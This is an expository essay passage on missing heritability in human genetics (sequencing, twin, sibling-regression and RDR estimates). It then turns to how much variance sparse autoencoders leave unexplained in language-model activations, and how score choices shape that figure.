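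Sequencing can make it harder to identify the responsible variant. In *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height*, Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 17 million sequenced variants at once in 426,462 people. Their model attributed 65.2 percent of the variance in height to these variants, compared with 63 percent for imputed variants in the same people. But at a threshold of 95 percent probability that an effect is real, it identified only 501 effects in the sequence data, compared with 2,070 in one of the imputed sets. They suggest that some of the signal may have moved from common variants to rarer ones that are harder to detect. They also suggest that in other cases, two imputed variants may both have been proxies for a third that only sequencing measures, so two apparent effects became one. They expect that selecting among the many rarer variants they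 left out will require millions of sequenced genomes.

Finding the right region is easier. For height, Hawkes and colleagues attributed all the heritability they found in rare variants to the segments that Yengo and colleagues had marked around their 12,111 common variants. Of 75 rarer variants that they found in the UK Biobank and confirmed in an American cohort, 64 lay in the same segments. So the rare variants that chips missed seem to act mostly through the same genes as the common ones. This fits the explanation that the missing heritability is spread across many tiny effects, although a rare variant that accounts for a tiny share of the variance can still have a large effect on a person who carries it.

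### What could make up the missing 12 percent

Variants with frequencies below 0.01 percent are an obvious candidate for the missing heritability. The main analysis left out the UK Biobank's roughly 760 million such variants. Unrelated people almost never share one, so GREML has almost no similarity between pairs to use. In a secondary analysis, Wainschtein and colleagues instead used differences in how many ultra-rare variants each person carries. If these variants affect a trait, people with more of them should vary more in that trait.

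Including ultra-rare variants typically changed the heritability estimates by about 6 percent in either direction. Gusev's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* puts the average addition at about 0.12 percent. The estimate for number of children rose from 0.074 to 0.126, close enough to the pedigree figure that the difference was no longer significant. But many traits had significantly negative estimates for the ultra-rare part. A share of variance cannot be negative, so such estimates usually mean that the model is wrong. The analysis is therefore weak evidence either way.

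Hawkes and colleagues had a similar problem with height. When they included very rare variants, their total came to 1.005, slightly more than the total variance. They then fitted a curve to the results for variants with frequencies above 0.01 percent and extended it to the rarest ones, which suggested a contribution of about 0.05. That would account for less than a third of the gap for height, and it assumes that the rarest variants follow the same curve.

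Structural variants, which are insertions, deletions and duplications of at least 50 letters, are another candidate. The UK Biobank used short-read sequencing, which reads DNA in small fragments and often cannot place long or repetitive changes. The UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium reliably identified 13,102 structural variants per person, compared with 22,636 in a study that used longer reads. The variants it found alter more letters per genome than single-letter variants do. Three quarters of them were each carried by fewer than 10 participants, so nearby SNPs will often be poor proxies for them. Wainschtein and colleagues found that places with several rare associations were 1.8 times as likely to lie near a structural variant already linked to the same trait, but nobody can calculate from this how much of the 12 percent structural variants explain.

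The study also missed some DNA because its reference genome, to which researchers align their sequences, lacks about 8 percent of the full sequence. Using a newer, complete reference, the team estimated that common variants in the missing parts would add 4.7 percent to the common-variant heritability, or about 3 of the 12 missing percentage points. The X chromosome, which the study also left out, might add up to 3 percent to the total heritability from sequencing, which is less than 3 points.

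Finally, interactions between genes, or correlations between genes and surroundings, may have inflated the pedigree estimates. The σ²_NA term is meant to remove this inflation, but it can do so only if the excess similarity falls with the square of relatedness. Gusev notes that a purely additive model generally fitted the relatives' data very well, which suggests that interactions are not large for most of these traits. Wainschtein and colleagues do not determine how much each of these sources contributes, and the shares probably differ from trait to trait.

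### How secure the rare-variant estimate is

The 20 percent figure for rare variants is less certain than the total. Wainschtein's team analysed 41 traits and kept 34, and one condition for keeping a trait was that its rare-variant heritability was at least marginally significant. Traits with little or no contribution from rare variants were more likely to drop out, so the average may be too high. Most of the common diseases they analysed showed no significant contribution from rare variants.

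Estimates for single traits also differ between methods. In the same cohort, Hawkes and colleagues attributed 11 percent of the heritability of height, and essentially none of the heritability of body-mass index, to variants with a frequency below 1 percent. Gusev notes that Wainschtein's estimate for body-mass index is significantly higher, probably because the data were processed differently. He advises against relying on the figure for any one trait until several groups have estimated it.

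Geography can also produce false associations, because rare variants are often recent and cluster in particular places. Hanson, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies*, tested for associations between rare variants and how far north people were born, which no variant causes. Some false associations remained after standard corrections for ancestry, and after a more detailed correction based on longer shared stretches of DNA. The same might happen with any trait that varies by region. Educational attainment calls for particular caution because rare variants make up about 43 percent of its estimated heritability, the largest share of any trait in Wainschtein's study. Correcting for ancestry and geography also lowered the heritability estimates for education and the reasoning test from 48–61 percent to 32–34 percent.

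Comparisons between siblings are much less vulnerable to this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's variants each child receives. Hanson and colleagues used data from 38,601 siblings to re-estimate 1,939 published associations with rare coding variants, and found that the effects were almost unchanged overall. For height, the effects shrank to about 71 percent of their published size, apparently more because of mate choice than geography. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so this shrinkage would halve the variance those variants explain, though the margin of error is wide.

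These estimates all come mainly from people of European ancestry, since the UK Biobank has fewer than 12,000 people in any other ancestry group. *Whole genome sequence analysis of blood lipid levels in >66,000 individuals* found contributions from rare variants in White, Black and Hispanic Americans, but with large standard errors. UK Biobank participants are also healthier than average, which probably makes the pedigree estimates for diseases too low and the shares of heritability captured too high. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, the pedigree estimates the study uses as its benchmark average only about 60 percent of typical twin estimates for the same traits.

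## Whether twin and family studies set the total too high

Wainschtein and colleagues recovered 88 percent of pedigree heritability from sequenced variants, but only about half of the heritability typically estimated from twins. Sequencing may still miss a lot, heritability may be unusually low in the UK Biobank, or twin studies may overestimate the total, in which case no amount of sequencing would close the gap.

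### How a twin estimate can err

The twin formula, h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), doubles the difference between two correlations, so it also doubles any error in that difference. Suppose genes account for 0.3 of the variance in a trait, and surroundings that twins of both kinds share equally account for 0.2. Identical twins then correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.35, and the formula correctly returns 0.3. If people also treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.1 to their correlation, the formula returns 0.5 instead of 0.3.

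Twin studies may overstate how much genes contribute to differences in earnings. *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 44,500 American twin pairs that attributed nearly a third of the variation in earnings to genes. But twins of the same sex tend to work at the same companies, which may inflate the estimate because identical twins are always the same sex, while only about half of fraternal pairs are.

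Twin researchers have two standard replies. Similar treatment matters only if it affects the trait, and dressing identical twins alike does not give them the same cholesterol level. Identical twins may also seek out similar surroundings because their genes give them similar tastes, which would make those surroundings one of the ways genes act. Twin correlations alone cannot settle the argument, because two correlations cannot determine three unknowns: h², c² and the extra similarity of identical twins' surroundings. Joseph (2026), in *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method*, argues that researchers should stop using the method for behaviour and psychiatric conditions.

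Mate choice, or assortative mating, biases the formula in the opposite direction. Keller (2023), in *Evidence of correlations between human partners*, covers 22 traits in published studies and 133 in the UK Biobank, and warns that positive correlations between partners can bias genetic studies. If partners' genetic values for a trait correlate at θ, fraternal twins share ½(1 + θ) of the additive variance instead of half. Identical twins still share all of it, so the formula returns

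h²(1 − θ).

If the true heritability is 0.8 and θ is 0.2, the twin estimate is 0.64, and the other 0.16 appears as an effect of shared environment. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* lists assortative mating among the favourite explanations for high twin estimates, but in this formula assortative mating can only lower them.

### Gene interactions and phantom heritability

Interactions between genes can push a twin estimate above any real quantity. Take a trait with an additive variance of 0.3 and a further 0.2 from interactions between pairs of genes. Identical twins share all of both. Fraternal twins share half the additive variance, but only a quarter of the interaction variance, because they have to share both members of a pair of variants and the chance of that is ½ × ½. The correlations are therefore

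r_MZ = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

r_DZ = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2

and the formula returns 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. That is twice the narrow-sense heritability of 0.3. It is also more than the broad-sense heritability of 0.5.

In this example, fraternal twins correlate at less than half the identical-twin figure, so the estimate for shared surroundings, 2r_DZ − r_MZ, is −0.1. That is a warning sign, because a share of variance can't be negative. But if shared surroundings actually account for 0.1 of the variance, the correlations become 0.6 and 0.3, the same as for a purely additive trait with a heritability of 0.6 and no effect of shared surroundings.

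In 2012 Or Zuk, Eric Lander and colleagues named the excess "phantom heritability". If geneticists found every variant behind the trait in the example and measured each additive effect perfectly, they would explain 0.3 of the variance. Half of the twin estimate of 0.6 would still seem to be missing. Zuk and colleagues calculated that interactions could account for 80 percent of the heritability then missing for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, if the disease arose from three interacting biological pathways.

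Their calculation showed what interactions could do, but not that Crohn's disease works this way. The following year, *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* estimated the heritability of 23 traits in 38,167 Icelanders, using both close and distant relatives, and got significantly lower figures than earlier family studies. The study also compared relatives from siblings to first cousins, and found that the excess similarity of close relatives came mostly from shared environment and less from dominance and epistasis.

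### Sibling regression

In *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings* (2006), Visscher, Medland and colleagues proposed a way to estimate heritability without comparing different kinds of relatives. At each place in the genome, a parent passes on one of two copies at random, so two siblings receive the same copy from that parent half the time. Across the whole genome, siblings share 50 percent of their DNA on average, but the share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Some pairs share 45 percent and others 55 percent, and the parents' income and region don't affect how much a pair shares.

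If πᵢⱼ is the share for siblings i and j, and a trait is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the expected product of their two values is

c² + πᵢⱼh².

Researchers regress the products on πᵢⱼ. The slope estimates heritability, and the intercept estimates the effect of everything else the siblings have in common. Unlike the twin formula, this method doesn't assume that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments.

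The drawback is a very weak signal. If heritability is 0.5, sibling pairs who share 54 percent of their DNA should correlate only 0.04 more strongly than pairs who share 46 percent. When siblings are not strongly correlated, the standard error of the heritability estimate with n pairs is roughly 1/(0.04√n). This gives 0.18 for 20,000 pairs, 0.09 for 80,000 and 0.035 for 500,000. As a result, the estimates were for years too noisy to settle much.

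Loïc Yengo, first author of the height study of 5.4 million people, and his colleagues used data from the consumer genetics company 23andMe to reach the largest of those sample sizes. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes*, a 2025 preprint, reports heritability estimates for 14 traits from about 500,000 sibling pairs. The estimates were 0.43 for type 2 diabetes, 0.34 for asthma, 0.34 for starting to smoke and 0.18 for alcohol consumption, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. The researchers also found that shared environment contributed significantly to behaviour and diabetes risk, and may have inflated earlier estimates that compared people from different families. Their own estimates were still larger than the heritability GWAS had accounted for.

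*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026. *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (Turkheimer 2026) was one of the first responses from a behaviour geneticist. Turkheimer points out that four of the 14 traits (birth weight, number of children, physical activity and handedness) did not reach significance by the study's own standards, and that the study left out education and cognitive ability because of "ethical restrictions". He also objects to its measure of personality, a single question about whether a person prefers to talk or listen. This measure had the highest heritability of any behavioural trait, 0.48, though siblings' answers correlated at only 0.11. An additive heritability of 0.48 would by itself make siblings correlate at 0.24. The heritability estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so it may be high by chance, or the heritability and the sibling correlation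 may be on different scales.

Sibling regression also makes the important assumption that one sibling's genes do not influence the other sibling. If a genetic tendency leads one sibling to smoke and the other copies, pairs who share the relevant variants will be more alike than the variants' direct effects would make them.

The regression also adds the full interaction variance to the additive variance, because a pairwise interaction contributes to the similarity of two relatives in proportion to πᵢⱼ², which rises as fast as πᵢⱼ itself near πᵢⱼ = ½. For the trait with 0.3 additive and 0.2 interaction variance, the regression gives 0.5, compared with 0.6 from twins.

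### Relatedness disequilibrium regression

In 2018 a team at the Icelandic company deCODE genetics extended the idea to pairs from different families. Their method, relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR), needs DNA from both parents of everyone in the sample. The team used the relatedness of two people's parents to calculate how related the two people should be on average. First cousins, for example, might be expected to share 12.5 percent of their DNA but actually share 11 or 14 percent. As with siblings, this deviation is due to chance, so it should be unrelated to how similar their environments are.

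The model for the covariance between all the trait values is

cov(Y) = v_g R + v_e R_par + c_ge R_o,par + σ²I.

R holds the relatedness of each pair, R_par the relatedness of their parents, and R_o,par the relatedness of each person to the other's parents. v_g is the variance due to direct genetic effects, which are the effects of a person's DNA on that person. v_e and c_ge capture environmental influences that follow the parents' DNA, most importantly genetic nurture, in which parents' variants affect a child through the home they create, whether or not the child inherits them. Because the model fits R and R_par together, only the chance deviations are left to determine v_g.

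The team tested several methods on traits simulated from real Icelandic DNA, with a true narrow-sense heritability of 40 percent. One of these, the kinship method, estimates heritability from pedigrees without accounting for the effects of a shared home.

| Simulated trait | RDR | Sibling regression | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive effects only | 39% | 41% | 40% |
| Children of the same mother share an environment | 39% | 41% | 76% |
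| Genetic nurture | 39% | 40% | 93% |
| Gene interactions explain a further 10% of variance | 41% | 50% | 44% |

A version of the kinship method that allowed for a shared home fixed the problem in the second row, but still gave 83 percent for the trait with genetic nurture. Parents' genes also affect the homes of nephews and cousins, because related parents share some variants and so create somewhat similar homes. Environments therefore become more similar as relatedness increases, and a single term for siblings cannot remove that pattern.

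Interactions barely affect RDR's estimate, because most of its pairs are distant relatives and πᵢⱼ² hardly changes when πᵢⱼ is close to zero. For the trait in the earlier example, RDR should give about 0.3, while sibling regression gives 0.5 and twin studies give 0.6. Estimates in that order would be a sign of interactions.

The method still assumes that the people in a pair do not influence each other genetically, but close relatives make up so few of the pairs that any bias should be small. It also misses some of the variance from rare variants. In simulations it captured about 88 percent of the variance from variants with frequencies between 0.1 and 1 percent, and it would miss most of the effect of new mutations.

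### The dispute over the twin estimates

The deCODE team applied RDR to 14 traits in a sample drawn from 54,888 Icelanders. For the nine traits with published Scandinavian twin estimates, the twin estimates averaged 63 percent and the RDR estimates 30 percent, and all nine differences were significant. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev uses this result to argue that twin estimates are about double the true figure. He compares RDR with estimates from the 23andMe siblings and from Wainschtein's sequenced genomes. The three methods make different assumptions and used separate samples, but each averaged about 30 percent. Kinship estimates averaged about 41 percent, and twin estimates 50 to 60 percent. He concludes that kinship estimates are inflated because closer relatives have more similar environments, and that twin estimates are inflated even more.

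Gusev rejects three other explanations for the gap between twin studies and within-family methods. Sibling regression includes the effects of very rare variants, apart from new mutations that siblings do not share. It also includes pairwise interactions, so large interactions should have made its average estimate higher than RDR's. Assortative mating affects twin studies and within-family methods equally, so it cannot create a gap between them.

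The agreement between averages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies mostly covered different traits. For height, one of the few traits they share, RDR gave an estimate of 55 percent in Iceland and sequencing gave 71 percent in Britain. Mate choice could explain the difference. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.2 between partners' genetic values would lower a heritability of 71 percent to a within-family estimate of 57 percent. But the same correction would raise the Swedish twin estimate from 81 percent to 101 percent, which is impossible, so either the correlation is smaller than 0.2 or something else inflates the twin estimate.

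*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* sets out the case of critics of Gusev's reading, who attribute some of the low estimates to noisy measurements. The UK Biobank used a short reasoning test with a reliability of about 0.61, so roughly 39 percent of the variance in scores is noise. Noise adds to the total variance but not to the genetic variance. Dividing by the reliability raises the sequencing estimate for the test from 33 percent to about 54 percent, and the pedigree estimate from 41 percent to about 66 percent. *Missing Heritability*, an earlier essay on the dispute, gives 60 percent as a typical twin estimate for adult IQ. Noise could therefore account for the entire gap between the pedigree and twin estimates for this trait.

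But a better test would not remove confounding between families. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compared siblings in a GWAS of 178,076 people. The estimated effects of variants were smaller within families than across the population for seven of 25 traits, including cognitive ability, education and smoking. The corrected figure of 54 percent may therefore include some environmental influence.

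Critics also point to unrepresentative volunteers, because a narrower range of people can raise or lower a heritability estimate. People in the Icelandic sample had about a third of a year more education than others their age. The deCODE team expected this kind of selection to raise heritability for many traits, so it would not explain why their estimates were low.

Wide margins of error are a serious problem for some traits, but not for the blood measurements. For creatinine, a waste product used to check kidney function, RDR gave 23 percent with a standard error of 4, and Swedish twins gave 59 percent with a standard error of 1.5. The blood measurements are also the hardest results to reconcile with Gusev's explanation. Kinship estimates that allowed for a shared home agreed almost exactly with RDR for creatinine (22 and 23 percent) and total cholesterol (32 and 31 percent), so environments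 that are more alike among closer relatives seem to matter little. Yet the twin estimate for cholesterol was 57 percent.

Genetic nurture cannot explain the twin estimates either. Identical and fraternal twins both grow up with their own two parents, so the parents' genes affect the home in the same way for both kinds of pair, and the subtraction removes that effect.

Interactions between pairs of genes also fit the blood traits poorly. Pairwise interactions would have to explain 24 percent of the variance in creatinine to raise a twin estimate from 23 to 59 percent, because the twin formula counts them one and a half times. Sibling regression should then give 47 percent, but in Iceland it gave 4 percent, with a standard error of 11. This check might miss interactions among many genes at once, since they make identical twins alike but barely affect how similar siblings are. The other possible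 explanations are surroundings or habits that only identical twins share, new mutations, and differences between the Swedish and Icelandic samples or in how each study took its measurements. Nobody has shown which of these is responsible.

Turkheimer accepts the low figures. He thinks twin estimates for behaviour were "way too high", for reasons researchers still do not fully understand, and that the true share is about half as large. But he rejects the idea that better methods are approaching one correct heritability for each trait, because heritability depends on how much genes and environments vary in a particular sample. On that view, differing estimates from Iceland and Sweden could both be right. Gusev agrees that the ideal test would apply every method to the same traits in the same people, and no study has yet done so.

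### Body-mass index and education

The averages also hide that the causes of the inflated total differ between traits. Body-mass index and educational attainment have similar heritabilities in the UK Biobank, but the within-family methods give different estimates for the two. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Method and sample | Body-mass index | Educational attainment |
|---|---|---|
| RDR, Iceland | 28.9% (6.3) | 17.0% (9.4) |
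| Whole-genome sequencing, UK | 33.9% (0.9) | 34.7% (0.9) |
| Pedigree, UK | 39.2% (2.3) | 40.9% (1.5) |
| Kinship allowing for a shared home, Iceland | 46.7% (2.5) | 52.4% (3.7) |
| Sibling regression, Iceland | 38.5% (12.0) | 39.7% (14.8) |
| Twins, Scandinavia | 65% (3.8) | 43% (3.6) |

For body-mass index, sequencing and RDR roughly agree, twin estimates are about twice as high, and sibling regression falls in between. Drawing on several studies, Gusev gives ranges of 29 to 34 percent for RDR and sequencing, 39 to 55 percent for sibling regression, and 65 to 75 percent for twins. Interactions would produce this order, and he considers them a plausible explanation for this trait. For instance, genes that affect appetite may have larger effects in families that keep a lot of food in the house. This kind of interaction, between genes and a shared environment, would raise the sibling and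 twin estimates but leave RDR's nearly unchanged.

The case is only suggestive, because the Icelandic sibling estimate does not differ significantly from the RDR estimate, and siblings who eat together may influence each other's weight. But if interactions are responsible, about 30 percent is the right total for a search that adds up one effect per variant, and sequencing has already reached that total.

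For education, by contrast, the kinship estimate is the highest, above even the twin estimate, and the RDR estimate is the lowest. Genetic nurture would produce this pattern, because well-educated parents can give their children advantages as well as genetic variants. It would also inflate estimates from unrelated people, including the sequencing estimate. Suppose a variant changes a child's education by one unit directly, and a parent's copy adds a third of a unit through the home. A GWAS measures the combined effect of 4/3 units. Variance depends on the square of the effect, so the variance explained is 16/9, or nearly 1.8, times the direct genetic variance.

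The deCODE team estimated from the Icelandic data that this inflation was about 1.69-fold for education. Dividing the UK sequencing estimate of 34.7 percent by 1.69 gives about 21 percent, close to RDR's 17 percent. The comparison is rough because Wainschtein and colleagues had already corrected for geography, which may have removed part of the same bias.

Larger sibling studies also point to a low figure. Gusev cites two that estimated the heritability of education. The first, with about 80,000 pairs, put it at 7.6 percent, with a standard error of 9.5, and the second, from Mexico City, put it at −10 percent, with a standard error of 11. The negative estimate must be partly due to chance. The first study's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11 to 26 percent, which includes the RDR estimate and excludes the twin estimate of 43 percent. So even the 35 percent that sequencing appeared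 to find for education is probably too high.

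## How much sparse autoencoders leave out, and of what total

As with heritability, the share that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains depends on the total it is measured against. Researchers choose which variance to count and which damaged network to use as a baseline, and these choices can change a score more than a better SAE would.

### Three scores for one reconstruction

As a formula, the fraction of variance unexplained is

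FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖².

Here E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that returns the mean for every token has an FVU of 1. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

Loss recovered compares the network's loss on the same text when it is intact, with the SAE inserted and under ablation:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model).

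Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.3. Ablating the activation by setting it to zero may raise the loss to 12, which is worse than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens (10.8). The SAE then recovers 8.7 of the 9 units of added loss, or 96.7 percent. If a milder ablation, such as substituting the average activation, raises the loss only to 5, the same SAE recovers 1.7 of 2 units, or 85 percent. In both cases the SAE raises perplexity by 35 percent.

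Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected to zero ablation because even a poor reconstruction can score well against it. They proposed instead to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the network with the SAE inserted. This is possible because language models improve predictably with training compute. Suppose loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. If inserting the SAE raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3, the network predicts text about as well as a model trained with 1/1.1²⁰, or about 15 percent, of the original compute.

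In 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The SAE avoided 98.2 percent of the increase in loss that zero ablation causes, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE inserted still matched that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Both figures describe a single layer of one model. The compute figure also doesn't show which abilities suffered, because the loss is an average over all tokens.

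### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

The choice of total matters most when activations vary far more in one direction than in any other. In a November 2026 study of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that the direction of greatest variance accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the total variance at the middle layers. They trace this to massive activations, unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values, which make certain tokens attract attention largely regardless of content.

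Let w₁ be that direction's share of the variance. The SAE error splits into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Therefore

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_direction + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content,

where "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside the dominant direction. SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, and error along it makes up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

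FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

In GPT-2, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w₁, is 0.9685. The SAE explains 99.56 percent of the total variance, so FVU_total is 0.0044. Dividing this by 1 − w₁, or 0.0315, gives 0.14, which means the SAE leaves 14 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.9989, so the same division multiplies the unexplained fraction by about 890, from 0.04 percent to 33 percent. An SAE that reconstructed only the dominant direction in Qwen would explain 99.89 percent of the total variance.

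| Model | Share of variance in one direction | Variance explained overall | Unexplained outside that direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B explains the smallest share of total variance in the table, but outside the dominant direction it leaves less unexplained than the SAEs for Llama and Qwen. Neither measure of variance predicts how much the network's loss rises. Pythia-70M, a small open research model, has the smallest unexplained share outside the dominant direction but the largest rise in loss.

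The 33 percent also depends on the autoencoders, not just on Qwen. Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries, with four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and trained them on 5 million tokens with 64 features active at a time. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the dictionary size lowered the unexplained share outside the dominant direction from 14.9 to 13.1 percent. Doubling the number of active features instead lowered it to 11.3 percent.

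Excluding the dominant direction from the total is also a choice, since the network uses that direction. The argument for excluding it is that a single number per token describes it, and including it makes improvements in other directions hard to see.

Many published scores avoid the problem through preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale every token's activation to the same length. After rescaling, the ratio of the FVU outside the dominant direction to the total FVU is 1.03, compared with 10.9 in the original activations. Gao and colleagues applied the same rescaling to GPT-4. The typical ratio is 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Alibaba's Qwen Scope. But Qwen Scope's developers excluded tokens with extreme activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan left out roughly the most extreme 0.8 percent of tokens, its ratio also fell to about 1.03.

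### What removing the direction changes

Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs with what they call a bypass, which spared the SAE from having to rebuild the dominant direction. They subtracted that direction from each activation, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the exact value back before passing the reconstruction to the network.

For Qwen, the unexplained share outside the direction fell from 33 to 22 percent, and the rise in loss shrank by 44 percent, from 0.115 to 0.065. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction, leaving about one for the rest of the signal. The gains were much smaller in the other models, where the unexplained share fell by 1 to 5 percent of its previous value and the rise in loss by 1 to 11 percent.

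The bypass also made the features with the largest ablation effects more reproducible across training runs. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that had a match in another run was 4 to 39.5 percent without the bypass and 73 to 99.5 percent with it. The features that cancel one another's side effects are mostly ones that jointly rebuild the dominant direction. Many combinations of features can do this equally well, so different runs learn different sets.

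The bypass hardly changed reproducibility across the whole dictionary, with matches for between 44 and 68 percent of features. It also changed average accuracy on simple classification tasks by less than a percentage point. Depending on the model, between 11 and 28 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction stayed unexplained. Massive activations therefore account for much of the misleading score but, outside Qwen, for very little of the unexplained remainder.

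### Explaining less variance but recovering more loss

A model's activations could have 90 percent of their variance in a direction that later layers ignore and 10 percent in one that determines the next token. An SAE that captured only the first direction would explain 90 percent of the variance without recovering any of the loss, whereas capturing only the second would recover all of the loss and explain 10 percent of the variance.

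*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in real networks. Much of the information in a layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately at several layers learn much of the same material. The team fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one selected layer to the next and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. They reconstructed the later layer by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later SAE's output.

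They compared this method with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, using dictionaries of 65,536 features. Depending on how many features were active, the new SAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4 percent of the variance and the ordinary ones 82.3 to 90.2 percent. But when they replaced all four layers at once, computing each reconstruction from clean activations, the new SAEs gave a lower loss than the ordinary ones at every setting. Their lowest loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

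The advantage was less consistent when later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had altered. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half the increase of 1.59 to 2.37 from ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs were usually better in a test that removed misleading associations by deleting features. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the new method reconstructs each later layer using features from earlier layers as well as its own.

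Explained variance is a better guide to the rise in loss within one SAE design than across designs. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between reconstruction error and the rise in loss when they varied only dictionary size. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating reconstruction, sparsity, downstream loss and how well features distinguish meanings as separate results.

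### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

If the remainder consisted entirely of features too minor for a given dictionary, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that, for a fixed number k of active features, the error followed

FVU ≈ A·n^−α + B,

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the constant B does not. For k = 32, their published coefficients give values of about 1.5 for A, 0.16 for α and 0.20 for B. The formula then predicts an unexplained share of 42 percent with 131,000 features, 30 percent with 16 million and 25 percent with a billion. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features, and the total never falls below 20 percent.

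Gao and colleagues at first saw no clear reason to expect a constant term, but including one substantially improved the fit. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that is much harder for a sparse dictionary to capture. Engels and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

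### Which concepts get a feature

The term that shrinks as the dictionary grows, at least, fits the explanation that the remainder consists of many tiny effects. Templeton and colleagues showed which features a larger dictionary adds. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

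Templeton and colleagues tested what determined whether a concept had a feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model each name, took the five features that responded most strongly, and had Claude write a description of each feature. A person then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often its name appeared in text. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one in n, where n is the number of features that ever became active. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, n was about 12 million. When they rescaled the frequencies by n, the curves for all three of their dictionaries roughly coincided.

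The rule resembles the detection threshold of a GWAS, in which a study of N people has a 50% chance of detecting a variant that explains 29.7/N of the variance. In an SAE, dictionary size takes the place of sample size. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary of roughly a billion active features. If every feature also needs a fixed number of examples, the training data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary.

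Rare features are harder to learn for two reasons. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so a feature 100 times rarer gets average updates 100 times smaller. A feature may also be absent from the training data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that a feature with frequency p is missing from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U. For a once-in-a-billion feature and 160 million samples, that probability is 85 percent, and repeating the same samples doesn't lower it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure in an SAE trained on bird photographs, which had no dedicated feature for purple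 underparts, a trait very few of the birds had.

However, an SAE can lack a feature for something and still capture the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that one feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. They also could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the SAE's training data or the network's, because the two datasets were very similar.

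Rare concepts may also account for little of the unexplained variance. A billion features that are each active on one token in a billion would average one active feature per token. The SAEs that left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained already had up to 300 active features per token. Unless rare features are unusually strong or stay active over long passages, adding a billion of them would barely change the fraction of variance unexplained, even if they determined the network's behavior on the few tokens where they appeared.

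### What an apparent floor shows

A constant in the fitted curve is evidence that adding more features of the same kind, at the same sparsity, will bring diminishing returns, but it isn't a strict mathematical limit. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature. It would do so by having a separate direction for every possible activation, and would therefore explain nothing. A fit over a limited range also can't distinguish a true constant from a term that shrinks very slowly. For example, an error that fell as n^−0.02, where n is the dictionary size, would drop by only 13 percent while the dictionary grew a thousandfold.

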